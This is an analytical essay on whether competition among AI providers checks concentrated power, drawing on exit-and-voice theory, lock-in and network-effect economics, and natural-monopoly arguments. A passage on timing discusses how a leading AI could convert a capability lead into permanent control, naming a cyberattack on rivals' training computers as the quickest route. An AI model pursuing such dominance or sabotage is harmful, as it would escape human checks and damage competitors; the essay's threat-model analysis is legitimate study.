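# Does user choice among competing AI providers limit the concentration of power?

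## The claim that choice among AI providers limits power

People usually get artificial intelligence (AI) from a provider, which is an organisation or decentralised network of computers that offers an AI model or a service built on one. Several providers compete for the same users. Some writers on technology conclude that this competition guards against concentration of power, in which a few people or organisations can make decisions that bind many others without effective checks. They argue that if one provider abused its position, its users would switch to another. Critics answer that users often find it hard to leave, that competing providers rely on the same chips and data centres, and that the most serious forms of power do not depend on customers.

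### The claim and its holders

Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur who writes about technology and politics, makes this claim in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*. The title contrasts a world of many strong models with a world of one all-powerful model. Srinivasan says we already live in the first, because many factions have built models, the models have converged on similar capabilities, and nobody has a huge lead. He infers that groups of people working with their own AIs will balance one another's power. He also thinks that AI currently spreads capability widely, because there are so many AI companies, small teams can do more with good tools, and developers keep releasing high-quality open models. His confidence rests partly on the limits of the systems he was describing, such as their need for people to prompt them and check their work. Those limits have loosened as AI agents have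 improved, and Srinivasan acknowledges that research could remove them.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, defends the same kind of world in *two ai futures to choose from*, mainly on grounds of safety and freedom. In the future he calls "Singleton", the most trustworthy developers happen to finish first, and everyone's safety depends on how well they designed a single ultra-powerful AI. In the "Plural" future, almost everyone has access to powerful AIs, and safety comes from resilience and from the checks that many holders of capability place on one another. Naam argues from history that plural societies have lasted and served their people better, and that over-concentration of power caused some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century. The fear of runaway AI, he says, rests largely on thought experiments, so he puts the burden of proof on anyone who would give up plurality.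 A reader's comment on the essay objected that diversity is not good in itself, and asked people to imagine a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The objection weakens Naam's case for optimism about safety, but not his point about tyranny, because AI could be widely misused without anyone coming to rule the world.

Both men are arguing against a common assumption. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on the blog of the AI researcher Beren Millidge, says that until recently most discussion of advanced AI assumed one system would end up in control. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post, makes a similar complaint about scenarios in which very capable AI arrives within a few years.

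Neither Srinivasan nor Naam explains how having multiple AIs would restrain anyone, but there are at least two ways it might. Rival AI powers could hold each other in check directly, as armed states do, even if no user changed provider. Or users could discipline each provider by being able to leave it. The first check could exist without the second. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, Srinivasan expected separate American, Chinese and Indian AIs, with the Chinese government keeping ultimate control over the Chinese version. These AI powers would balance one another, but a person living in China might have no choice among them.

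In its strongest form, the claim is that when several providers offer comparable services and people can switch between them, no provider can impose terms that most of its users would refuse, because it would lose the users, revenue and data its position depends on. This is more specific than a claim about how many AIs exist.

### Exit and voice

The reasoning is much older than AI. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways the managers of a failing organisation find out that something is wrong. Members or customers leave and revenue drops, which he called exit, or they stay and complain to management or anyone else who will listen, which he called voice. Srinivasan borrowed the pair for a 2013 talk to start-up founders. According to Reason's *Tech Should Make It Easier To Escape Government Control*, he counted both joining a competitor and founding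 something new as forms of exit.

The political theorist Robert Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, finds two conflicting theses about exit in Hirschman's book. The first is that exit weakens voice. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about education move their children first, and the school loses the people who would have fought to improve it. The second is that exit strengthens voice, because a complaint carries more weight when the person making it can credibly threaten to leave. Taylor combines the two to predict how the most vulnerable fare when leaving starts out prohibitively hard and becomes easier. At first they are worse off, because only the advantaged can leave. If leaving keeps getting easier, they gain, because they too can leave or threaten to. Applied to AI, this would mean that making it modestly easier to switch providers could help software firms with technical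 staff and leave less expert users with a worse service and fewer allies.

Taylor's larger argument belongs to republicanism, the tradition in political philosophy that understands freedom as the absence of domination. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, under which one agent dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices "with impunity and at will", whether or not it does so. Taylor argues that competitive markets remove this capacity. In a perfectly competitive market, a seller can't overcharge with impunity, because it would lose trade, and can't set prices at will, because supply and demand fix them. He traces the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is not absolutely dependent on any one of them. Similarly, an AI user with many providers to buy from would not be absolutely dependent on any one provider.

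Sellers in such a market still have discretion, but Taylor thinks this need not give them arbitrary power. His example is a diner who orders the chef's choice at a sushi restaurant. The chef decides what the diner eats but has no arbitrary power over her, provided that she expects to enjoy the meal, shared understandings limit what the chef may serve, and there are plenty of other affordable places to eat. Taylor does not discuss AI, but letting an AI service pick one's news or draft one's letters is a comparable decision, and the same tests apply to it.

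The obvious objection is that leaving protects only people who have somewhere acceptable to go. Taylor largely accepts this, arguing that exit restrains power only if it is legal, economically feasible, and costly to the abuser. The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh, whom he answers, argues that the effort of finding another job and the risk of unemployment keep workers with employers who mistreat them, so workers should also have a say inside the firm. Taylor concedes that unions and job protections may have been the best defence available in places like Butte, Montana, where the Anaconda copper company was for decades close to being the only employer, if governments could not create competition there. Elsewhere he would rather make leaving easier through antitrust enforcement, relocation vouchers or a basic income. The philosophical case for exit therefore calls for government intervention in markets,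 though Taylor acknowledges that the officials who keep exit open acquire discretion that they can misuse.

An acceptable alternative must also differ in the power it holds over users. Suppose that every provider reserves the right to read its users' conversations and to close accounts without appeal. Users could still choose among providers that competed on price and speed, but they could not escape either power by switching.

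### Three kinds of power

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three things.

Economists study market power, a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen its product without losing most of its customers. Exit directly limits this power, because a firm doesn't have it if most of its customers would leave in response. Taylor's claim is about this kind of power, as he argues for freedom from domination in economic exchange.

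Power over infrastructure lies with whoever controls what providers need, such as chips and data centres. Its holder may never deal with the public. If a user switches between two chatbots that run on the same company's computers, that company may lose nothing.

Power over political decisions is the ability to make law, command force or settle who governs. It reaches people who are not customers of any AI provider, since a government can use AI to watch or police them too. Taylor's *Commercial Republicanism* (2024) distinguishes the domination of citizens by states from the domination of citizens by other citizens, and exit does not work equally well against both. A dissatisfied resident can often move to another city. But Taylor writes in *Exit Left* that escaping an abusive national government is hard for everyone except large corporations and a global elite, so exit puts little pressure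 on nation-states outside narrow areas such as corporate tax.

One kind of power can lead to another. Profits from a popular service can pay for data centres, and control of data centres can give a company leverage over a government. But each kind of power needs separate evidence. A price war among chatbot providers would be good evidence that none of them has much market power, but almost no evidence about who could switch off all the chatbots.

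### The layers beneath an AI service

A tenant might photograph a letter from her landlord and ask an assistant on her phone whether the rent increase is lawful. The maker of the phone's operating system has a large say in which apps she can install. The app sends the photograph to a model, the trained program that reads the letter and writes an answer. The app's maker may have built the model or may rent it from another company. The model runs in a data centre, which often belongs to a cloud company that rents out computing power. The data centre uses specialised chips, which one firm may design and another manufacture, and the manufacturer needs extremely intricate machines from other suppliers. The AI supply chain thus consists of chip-making machines, chips, data centres and clouds, models, applications, and the devices that applications run on.

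If the tenant distrusts the answer, she can install a rival app, but it may rent the same model as the first. She has no ordinary way of finding out whether the cloud company or the chips have changed, and she is still using the same phone. With an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, she could run the model on her own computer instead of in the cloud, but the computer would still need chips.

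By moving, she also gives up an assistant that held her lease and earlier correspondence, and that she had learned how to get useful answers from. A switching cost is whatever a user loses in money, time, data or habit by moving to another provider. Lock-in occurs when these costs keep users with a provider they would otherwise leave. Users can reduce the risk by multihoming, or using two or more competing providers at once, so that they always have a working alternative. Leaving is harder when there is a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. If the tenants in her building share their documents through one assistant, she loses access to those documents by leaving alone, even if all her neighbours would also prefer the rival.

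### Six conditions

For user choice to limit concentration of power in all three senses, six conditions have to hold together:

| Condition | Evidence that bears on it | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Usable rivals exist | Economic models of leaders and followers; tests of open-weight models; market shares | Followers fall steadily further behind |
| The rivals do not depend on one controller | Ownership of chips, data centres and clouds; cases in which a supplier withdrew access | One firm or state could disable most providers |
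| Users can leave at bearable cost | Economic theory of lock-in; legal and product documents on what users can take with them | Users stay with a provider they would otherwise leave |
| Users notice abuse and act on it | Experiments on switching in search and browsers; a user boycott | Most people keep a worse product because it is the default |
| Their leaving removes something the controller needs | Revenue and behaviour after a boycott; scenarios with automated institutions | The controller keeps its income, labour and force after users go |
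| All this happens before a lead becomes irreversible | Theory of self-improving AI; scenario analysis | The leader's capabilities double many times before rivals catch up |

The number of providers is a poor test of whether usable and independent rivals exist. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* points out that a plural world could contain a handful of AIs or an almost unlimited number. A handful can coordinate. Taylor cites hospitals that jointly "standardise" nurses' wages, and an agreement among Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe not to solicit one another's employees. Although each of those companies had many rivals, engineers' options were narrower than one would expect from the number of employers.

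Users can notice some abuses more easily than others. A price rise shows up on a bill, but a user gets no such sign that a model is slanting its answers on one political question unless she happens to ask a second provider the same question. Data on how many people leave are also hard to interpret. Low switching could mean that users are heavily locked in, or that the threat of their leaving works so well that providers improve their terms in advance. Telling these apart takes further evidence, such as what users do when someone makes switching easier.

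Leaving limits a controller's power only if it takes away something the controller needs. Consumers supply revenue and data, and a provider with large government contracts might survive without them. Workers and soldiers supply labour, which is harder to replace. Srinivasan argued in his Cognitive Revolution interview that an AI could not easily rule through people, because a thousand employees have a thousand sets of interests and will refuse orders that go too far against them, whereas drones have no interests and never defect. He meant this as reassurance about AI that still needs human labour. *liberty by design* applies the same reasoning to a future with full automation. Companies, governments and armies all need human labour today, so the people in them can refuse, blow the whistle or walk out, but an institution that had automated all its work would no longer face that restraint.

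The condition about timing is the most speculative. Millidge's essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* examines what would let one AI turn a head start into permanent dominance. This depends on the size of the lead and the returns to self-improvement, meaning how much each round of an AI's work on its own successor adds to the next round. If returns stay proportional, capability grows exponentially; if they diminish, growth slows and rivals have time to narrow the gap. For the leader to pull permanently ahead, its capability must also double in much less time than the gap between it and its nearest competitor.

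If the leader and follower improve along the same exponential curve, the leader is 2^(D/T) times as capable as the follower, where D is the lead in time and T is the doubling time. With a six-month lead and a six-month doubling time, the leader remains twice as capable. With the same lead and a one-week doubling time, the leader is 2^26, or about 67 million, times as capable.

Millidge leans weakly against the fast case because training a successor model commonly takes three to six months, and getting more computing power and electricity takes months or years. Returns so far also seem to be diminishing, since each equal improvement in a model's training score has required doubling the resources. He says he could be wrong if an AI could learn new skills without retraining, or improve the ordinary software around it as quickly as code can be written. Even then, the leader would have to turn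 its lead into control before rivals caught up. Millidge thinks buying up talent and computing power or gaining political influence would probably take too long when competitors are months behind. He names a cyberattack on rivals' training computers as the most obvious quick route. Customers who leave can weaken a company that is trying to buy dominance, but they have no evident way to stop a cyberattack.

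## Economic theory: what keeps users from leaving

Economic research on what keeps customers from leaving a seller grew quickly in the 1980s, with a focus on banks, airlines and computer makers. Its models describe switching costs and network effects, two obstacles that AI users may also face. Economists treat them separately because they affect the number of surviving firms differently.

### Switching costs

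*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) says that a customer faces a switching cost whenever she makes an investment specific to her current seller that she would have to repeat with a new one. For example, moving a bank account takes time, and switching software means learning the new package. Airlines create switching costs deliberately with frequent-flyer schemes.

Suppose a user pays $20 a month for an AI service, an equally good rival charges $15, and she values the time and trouble of switching at $60. Switching saves her $5 a month, so it takes 12 months to make up the $60. If she expects to need the service for less than a year, or doesn't look that far ahead, she stays. More generally, she switches only if the monthly advantage, multiplied by the number of months she expects to benefit, exceeds the switching cost. If she looks a year ahead, her provider can charge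 up to $5 a month more than the rival, or offer a service worth that much less to her, and still keep her.

The $5 could also be a loss of quality. Suppose both providers charge $15, but hers has started slipping paid recommendations into its answers, and she would pay $4 a month to avoid them. That comes to $48 a year, which is less than $60, so she stays. In their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) point out that firms can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as easily as through high prices. They add that if a contract can't specify future quality, fixing the price doesn't easily solve the problem.

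This sum limits a provider's power less than it limits its prices. A user can't count a decline in honesty until she notices it, and she counts only her own loss. Each user might value avoiding a political slant in the answers at only a few cents a month, though the slant could matter a great deal to their country.

In the standard model of switching costs, two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods, and neither can commit in the first period to a price for the second. If each period is a year, serving her costs either firm $180 a year, and switching costs her $60, then the rival will not charge less than $180 in the second year and her provider can charge just under $240, or about $20 a month. Both firms anticipate this $60 profit and compete for it in the first year by cutting the price below cost, to $120, or $10 a month. In general, if the cost of serving her is c₁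 in the first period and c₂ in the second, and the switching cost is s, she pays c₁ − s and then c₂ + s. Economists call this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff".

Over the two years she pays $360, the same as she would have paid if moving were free, because the early discount offsets the later overcharge. But the provider is still free to choose how to treat her in the second year. Taylor, following Pettit, defines domination as the power to interfere in someone's choices with impunity. The provider has that power over her, up to a value of $60, even if it compensated her in advance.

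Even the financial compensation is often incomplete. Farrell and Klemperer note that firms may spend their expected profits on advertising instead of discounts, and that very low introductory prices can attract people who leave as soon as the offer ends. In most richer models, switching costs raise firms' profits overall. In a 1988 model by Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro, each period has one new customer and one old customer who is already locked in. The firm that holds the old customer sells only to him, at a high price. The other firm charges less, though still more than its costs, and wins the newcomer. In the next period they swap roles. Both firms make money even though their products are identical, because neither tries hard to take the other's customer.

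Switching costs alone do not usually produce a monopoly. A firm with many locked-in customers gains more from overcharging them than from attracting new ones, so it sets higher prices and loses market share to smaller rivals. Economists call this the fat-cat effect. In a model by Alan Beggs and Klemperer, the market shares of two firms return to a stable level after any shock. Several providers would therefore probably survive, each able to mistreat its own users to some degree.

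Farrell and Klemperer warn, however, that if larger firms also have lower costs, the leader may undercut everyone and take the whole market. Newcomers can easily survive by selling to customers who have not yet chosen a provider, but they struggle if they need to win over a rival's existing customers to reach a viable size. While the number of AI users grows quickly, an entrant has plenty of new users to sell to. Once growth slows, it has to persuade rivals' users to switch despite the trouble of moving.

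The number of rivals also matters when firms can offer special terms to people who switch. If there are only two firms, a customer who leaves one must go to the other, which can profit from her. With three or more, at least two compete for anyone willing to leave. Large customers also have defences that individuals lack. A business that has learned to use two suppliers has both competing for its future orders, so it may be worth switching once just to gain a second supplier.

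### Network effects

Network effects can be direct or indirect. A telephone becomes more useful as more people have one, which is a direct effect. A computer becomes more useful as more people use it, because programmers then write more software for it, which is an indirect effect.

Suppose a service is worth 10 to a user on its own, plus 20 times the share of all users who belong to its network. If one network has 80% of users and the other has 20%, the larger is worth 10 + 16 = 26 and the smaller is worth 10 + 4 = 14. To attract even one user from the larger network, the smaller must make up the difference of 12 through a lower price or higher quality.

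The users could still be better off moving together. If the smaller service improves by 5, someone who moves alone gets 19 instead of 26, so nobody moves. If everyone moved at once, each would get 35. A provider can therefore keep users who would all prefer its rival, even if they know the others would too, as long as they can't act together. The threat of exit has to come from a group, which makes it much harder to carry out than one person cancelling a subscription.

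The larger network may have got ahead for reasons that have little to do with merit. Klemperer credits the economist Brian Arthur, among others, with showing that when people choose one after another, the market is unstable early on and locked in later. The numbers above produce the same pattern if half of the arriving users prefer service A by 4 and half prefer service B by 4. Everyone picks their favourite until the split reaches 60/40, where the larger network's advantage is 4. A chance run of early arrivals can push the split past that point, after which even people who would otherwise prefer the smaller service join the larger one, and its share keeps growing.

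Expectations can protect a leader in the same way. Klemperer, building on work about competing networks by Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, argues that if everyone believes a firm could always win the market back by offering the best product, everyone sensibly chooses that firm. The firm may then never make the best product, because it faces no pressure to do so even though rivals exist and users are free to leave.

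Interoperability removes the gap. If users of either service can reach everyone on both, each service is worth 10 + 20 = 30, and the smaller one only has to be slightly better to attract people. Multihoming narrows the gap more gradually. If a quarter of the larger network's users also join the smaller one, the smaller reaches 40% of users and is worth 18, which cuts the gap from 12 to 8. If everyone uses both, the gap disappears.

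Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe four routes: uncoordinated adoption, negotiation in a standards body, following a leader, and the use of multihoming and converters that let one product work with another. Farrell and Klemperer recount that in the early American telephone industry, the dominant Bell system refused to connect calls with independent local companies, and some customers responded by subscribing to both. Bell's refusal fits the theory that the biggest firm often has the most to lose from compatibility, because compatibility cancels the advantage of a large user base. Klemperer concludes that policymakers should cautiously favour compatibility and look most closely at markets where a firm has chosen to be incompatible.

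### The dispute over famous cases

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it became the standard through small accidents, such as a typing contest won by an especially good typist who happened to use it, and that it survived even though other layouts, notably Dvorak, were better. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. They have also disputed that Betamax was better than VHS, the video format that beat it. In later work on software, they found that the winning products tended to be the better ones and that prices did not systematically rise after one product had taken the market.

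If they are right, the most famous evidence that markets lock people into bad products is weak. Farrell and Klemperer reply with an argument about new typists, who have no old habit to unlearn. Suppose typists spend a fifth of their working time typing and QWERTY makes them 5% slower. Learning it then lowers their output by 1%. They learn it anyway, so being able to use the same keyboards as everyone else must be worth at least that much. The calculation depends on the disputed 5% figure. If QWERTY is no slower, the argument doesn't show how strong the network effect is. Farrell and Klemperer answer that the keyboard problem differs between languages and has changed over time, while QWERTY has hardly changed, and it would be remarkable if one layout were best in all those settings.

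Which keyboard is better matters less for the question of power, because users can be locked in to an excellent product too. The danger is that its owner could later make it worse without losing them. QWERTY is a poor example of this danger because no company controls the layout. The software findings are more relevant because those products had owners. They count against the simplest prediction, that a winner will raise its prices, but they are weaker evidence about what an owner could do if it wanted something other than money.

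### What an AI user would lose by moving

An ordinary chatbot has few direct network effects. It explains a lease no better when the user's neighbour also uses it. Network effects do arise when people share documents or projects through one service, or when outside developers write tools for whichever service is most popular. Separately, more users may give a provider more data to improve its model.

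Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, apply the older theory to language models. They cite the work on QWERTY and increasing returns to warn that the market could settle on inferior models, but they also say that rapid progress prevents stable dominance. The warning is based on earlier studies of other technologies, while the claim about rapid progress is their own assertion. They do not assess which effect is stronger.

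Switching costs look more important for AI. A user learns how to phrase requests and which answers to distrust, and the service may store a memory of her that she can't take to a competitor. Someone who has already learned to use two chatbots faces no further learning costs when she switches between them, but transaction costs, such as the work of transferring files and reconnecting accounts, recur with each move. Both kinds of cost are low for occasional users.

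A company that builds a product on someone else's model has much more to lose by switching. Its engineers write instructions that suit the model, test how it fails, and connect it to the company's data and software. Even if a rival model is as capable overall, they may have to redo much of this work.

### When experience ties a company to one model

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model this kind of lock-in. In the first period, an established developer sells access to its model to a company that adapts it into an application. In the second, a new developer offers an alternative, and the company chooses between them. The two models are equally capable, so the choice depends on fees and on how much work each model takes to adapt.

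Using the first model gives the company's staff experience that makes the same model easier to adapt next time. The developer chooses how much to publish about the model and the tools for adapting it. This openness makes its own model easier to use at once, but some of what it publishes also makes the rival's model easier to adopt later. If fees are equal in the second period, the company stays when kQ ≥ η, where Q is the effort it put into adapting the first model, k is how strongly that experience eases later adaptation, and η is the developer's openness.

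The developer chooses among three strategies. Under "Harvest" it charges a high fee, opens up fully and lets the customer go. Under "Defend" it keeps the high fee but publishes less, so that leaving is harder. Under "Dominate" it charges a low fee to encourage heavy use, which builds enough experience to hold the customer even though the developer publishes more. The formulas give these results for the values Xu and colleagues use in several of their illustrations, where the high fee is 2.5, the low fee 0.5 and full openness 1.5:

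| Strength of learning (k) | Strategy | First fee | Openness | Model used in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | The rival's |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | The original |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | The original |

A cheap and fairly open AI model can therefore be part of a strategy for keeping customers, so low prices and published tools are poor evidence that customers are free to leave. The lock-in is mild in one respect, because over the range the economic model covers, the developer has to match its rival's low fee in the second period to keep the customer.

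In this model, a law requiring full openness would always free the customer to leave, but it might not make people better off. A developer that can't keep the customer from leaving later has no reason to offer a low fee at the start. Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap if the combined early loss to developers, the customer and its users exceeds the later gain. With k at 0.26, the requirement raises the first fee from 0.5 to 2.5, the customer puts less effort into its application, and total welfare falls by about 3%. With k at 0.25, the same requirement raises welfare. The trap can also disappear if some of the customer's experience carries over to the rival's model.

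Someone worried about concentrated power might accept the trap so that users can still leave, since the welfare total doesn't include the value of that option. The economic model also normally assumes that a rival with an equally capable AI model will appear, though this is uncertain, and it leaves out the race to build better ones.

### When locked-in customers stop checking

Lock-in may also discourage customers from looking for problems. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor, its customer, and a regulator that can punish harm only when there is evidence. The vendor decides how much to spend on preventing harm and how far to open its system to inspection. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system.

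Monitoring costs money, and it is worthwhile only if the customer can act on the findings, such as by demanding compensation or credibly threatening to leave. A threat to leave isn't credible when switching costs are high, so the customer monitors less. The regulator then gets less evidence, and the vendor faces a smaller expected penalty and spends less on preventing harm. The vendor still produces the documents its buyers require, because it can't sell without them. Burnat and Davidson call this combination of adequate paperwork and inadequate prevention "proxy compliance".

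In the model's worked example, the probability of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing to prevent it. When switching costs are high, the customer hardly monitors the vendor, and the probability is 0.37. Making it easier to switch vendors triples the monitoring and lowers the probability to 0.27. Adding strong independent audits as well lowers it to zero. In the model, strong enough audits can raise prevention to the socially best level however locked in the customer is, because audits produce evidence without the customer's help.

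This complicates the case for exit, because if users stop checking when they couldn't act on what they found, nobody may learn of the abuse that was supposed to make them leave. But the results also suggest that inspection by outsiders can make up for much of what exit fails to do. Burnat and Davidson concede that audits can themselves become a formality when auditor and vendor both want to look rigorous.

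The model has only one vendor, and its customer never leaves. It represents all competition with a single number for the switching cost. Most of the other values in the example are set to 1 for convenience, so the fall from 0.37 to 0.27 is not an estimate of what easier switching would achieve in practice.

### How large the effects are

All these models show how lock-in could arise and what would weaken it, but their results depend on inputs such as the $60 cost of moving, the network value of 20 and the learning strength of 0.26. With sufficiently different values, a user who is trapped in the model would leave instead.

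Estimates from other industries vary widely. Among the studies that Farrell and Klemperer review, one puts the cost of switching lenders in Norway at about 4% of the loan. Another estimates that the existing base of users accounted for up to 30% of the price of the leading spreadsheet in the late 1980s. A study of breakfast cereals finds an average switching cost of $3.43, more than the price of any brand. Trying a new cereal takes no training or equipment, so this figure probably includes people's taste for particular brands. Most of these studies assume that customers ignore the future, although the theory is largely about what customers and firms expect.

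Evidence is more convincing when switching becomes easier or harder while little else changes. American companies once had to give up their toll-free telephone numbers to change carriers. After they gained the right to keep the numbers, the largest carrier cut its prices substantially, which suggests that the old rule had helped keep those prices high.

For AI, Xu and colleagues propose an experiment. Researchers would give application teams different amounts of practice with one model, then set them new tasks, some on that model and some on a rival's, with the same quality target. They would measure how much practice saves on the familiar model and how much of that saving carries over to the rival's. If most of it carries over, practice with one model does little to keep a company from switching.

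## Economic theory: whether rivals can keep up with the leader

A user who can switch for free still needs a good enough provider to switch to. Theories of lock-in, such as the model by Xu and colleagues, mostly assume that one exists. Some economists and legal scholars doubt that such alternatives will last. They argue that advanced AI models may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

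### The case for a natural monopoly

Railways, electric grids and telephone networks are the classic examples of natural monopolies. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), the legal scholar Tejas Narechania concludes that some applications of machine learning may also be natural monopolies, particularly where development costs are high and network effects are strong.

Formally, let C(Q) be the cost of supplying a quantity Q. A single firm supplies Q most cheaply if C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) for every way two firms could split Q into Q₁ and Q₂.

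Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and each user costs $20 a year to serve. One provider with 100 million users spends $3 billion, or $30 per user. Two providers with 50 million users each must both train a model, so together they spend $4 billion, or $40 per user. If one provider has 80 million users and the other has 20 million, the larger one's cost is $32.50 per user and the smaller one's is $70. The larger provider could charge $40 and make a profit, while the smaller one would lose $30 on every user if it matched that price.

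In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) apply this reasoning to the models behind chatbots and image generators. Training takes a lot of computing power, and good data can be expensive to buy, clean and label. They expect that in some fields, perhaps many, only one or a few models will emerge for each type of application.

The fixed cost has also been growing. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, rose about threefold a year over 15 years. If the market stayed the same size, this growth would leave room for fewer and fewer developers. But better models attract more customers, and they think it unclear whether the required investment or the expected profits will rise faster.

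### How many providers the market can support

In the most direct reply, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib (2026) argue that training costs are small compared with the market, though large in dollars. They suggest that training GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, may have cost about $1 billion. They put the cost of serving ChatGPT's users at perhaps $5 billion, and OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion.

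On these figures, one provider serving everyone would spend $6 billion, and two would together spend $7 billion. The condition for a natural monopoly still holds, as it does whenever there is a fixed cost and each additional user costs the same to serve. But the second provider adds only 17% to the total cost, which may be a reasonable price for a choice.

The same figures give a rough idea of how many providers could survive. If R is the market's total revenue, V the total cost of serving users and F the fixed cost each provider must cover, the market can support (R − V)/F providers. With R at $13 billion, V at $5 billion and F at $1 billion, it can support eight.

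The result depends heavily on F, and $1 billion is probably too low an estimate. Korinek and Vipra point out that estimates of training costs usually count only the final run and omit the trial runs before it. Providers also have to pay researchers. If staying competitive costs $4 billion a year, the same market supports two providers, and at $8 billion it supports one. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies are losing money, and attribute the losses mainly to spending on research and growth. But if a company must repeat the research for every new model, that spending is a recurring fixed cost and belongs in F.

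The formula also assumes that competition doesn't drive prices down. If two factories sell identical ping-pong balls, they undercut each other until the price only just covers the cost of making one more ball, and neither recovers the cost of its factory. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought that AI was close to this point. Leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs, according to many observers, and the best models were close substitutes. In a ranking based on users' blind choices between two answers, the top model would have beaten the second about 55% of the time. This is a problem for the claim that user choice limits power, because having similar models makes it easy for users to switch providers but hard for several providers to recover their training costs.

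Goldstein and Salib reply that AI products differ in ways users care about. One person may find Claude's manner less irritating than ChatGPT's, and another may pay for both because each does some tasks better. These differences let several firms charge more than their variable costs, but they also make some of each firm's customers reluctant to leave.

Price competition today is weak evidence about whether the AI market will stay competitive. Korinek and Vipra note that in many digital platform markets, firms competed fiercely and lost heavily for years before one or a few came to dominate. Companies accepted these losses because they hoped to be the survivor. A price war is therefore likely both in a market that will stay competitive and in one that is becoming a monopoly.

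### When computing capacity is scarce

The natural monopoly argument is strongest when serving another user costs almost nothing. Narechania and Sitaraman cite an estimate that Microsoft might need more than 20,000 servers to offer ChatGPT to everyone who used Bing. At their figure of $200,000 for an eight-chip server, that would cost over $4 billion. The estimate dates from the early days of ChatGPT, and chips have improved since. Narechania and Sitaraman treat this expense as another barrier to small firms. But high serving costs also make the shared cost of training a smaller part of the total, which weakens the case that one firm can serve the market more cheaply than two.

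Capacity limits can make it cheaper for two providers to serve the market than for one. Suppose the provider in the first example has enough chips to serve 60 million users at $20 each, and must pay $50 for each user beyond that. Serving 100 million users now costs it $1 billion in fixed costs + $1.2 billion + $2 billion = $4.2 billion. Two providers that can each serve 50 million users at $20 still spend $4 billion together. Goldstein and Salib make the same point about ping-pong balls, noting that once the first factory is full, it may be cheaper for a second firm to build another than for the first firm to expand.

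This helps competition only if the second provider can get chips on similar terms. Goldstein and Salib themselves describe companies competing for scarce, cutting-edge chips. In a general shortage, those that already own or have contracted for capacity hold the advantage.

A shortage of capacity can also make exit less effective. If 30 million people want to leave the leading provider and its rivals have spare capacity for 10 million, most of those people will have to stay or accept a slower or more expensive service. Someone who tests a rival might find it excellent even if it couldn't take in a large share of the leader's users.

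### What it costs to catch up

Goldstein and Salib's most important claim is that rivals don't need to match the leader's spending. They say that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap. They expect this fast following to continue indefinitely, for two reasons.

The first is that training methods keep improving. Goldstein and Salib cite a 2024 study of algorithmic progress by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI for an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. This amounts to a 2.8-fold fall each year. If the cost falls r-fold a year, a model that costs $1 billion today will cost $1 billion ÷ r^t after t years. The first row of the table uses the cited estimate, and the others are assumptions that show how much depends on the rate:

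| Yearly fall in cost | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | $595 million | $354 million | $125 million |
| 6-fold | $408 million | $167 million | $28 million |
| 16-fold | $250 million | $63 million | $4 million |
| 60-fold | $129 million | $17 million | $0.3 million |

At the cited rate, waiting six months cuts the cost of a model by about 40%, to $595 million, but few organisations can spend that much. If "cheap" means a tenth of the original price, the follower has to wait about 27 months. For that to happen in six months, costs would have to fall 100-fold a year. Cheaper chips help a little. Korinek and Vipra's figures imply that a dollar bought about a third more computing power each year. If the estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only better methods, this would further reduce the six-month cost to around $520 million.

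Goldstein and Salib's main example suggests a faster decline. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. That is a 20-fold fall in about 21 months, or roughly 5.5-fold a year, and since V3 was better, the cost of matching GPT-4 must have fallen even faster. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure left out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's methods.

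The example also covers too long an interval to show whether rivals can keep up with the leader. Goldstein and Salib's summary pairs V3 with GPT-4o, but they give no training cost for that model. They compare V3's cost with that of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, so the comparison shows what a follower saved by waiting nearly two years. If costs fall 5.5-fold a year, matching a $1 billion model after six months would still cost about $425 million.

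The second reason for fast following is that each gain in performance takes much more computing power than the last. Goldstein and Salib say that doubling a model's performance requires several orders of magnitude more computing power. Suppose it takes 1,000 times as much. Under the power law they describe, a model trained with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then perform 79% as well, and one trained with 35% would perform 90% as well. A follower that waited six months and settled for 90% of the leader's performance would pay about $210 million, instead of the $595 million needed to match it.

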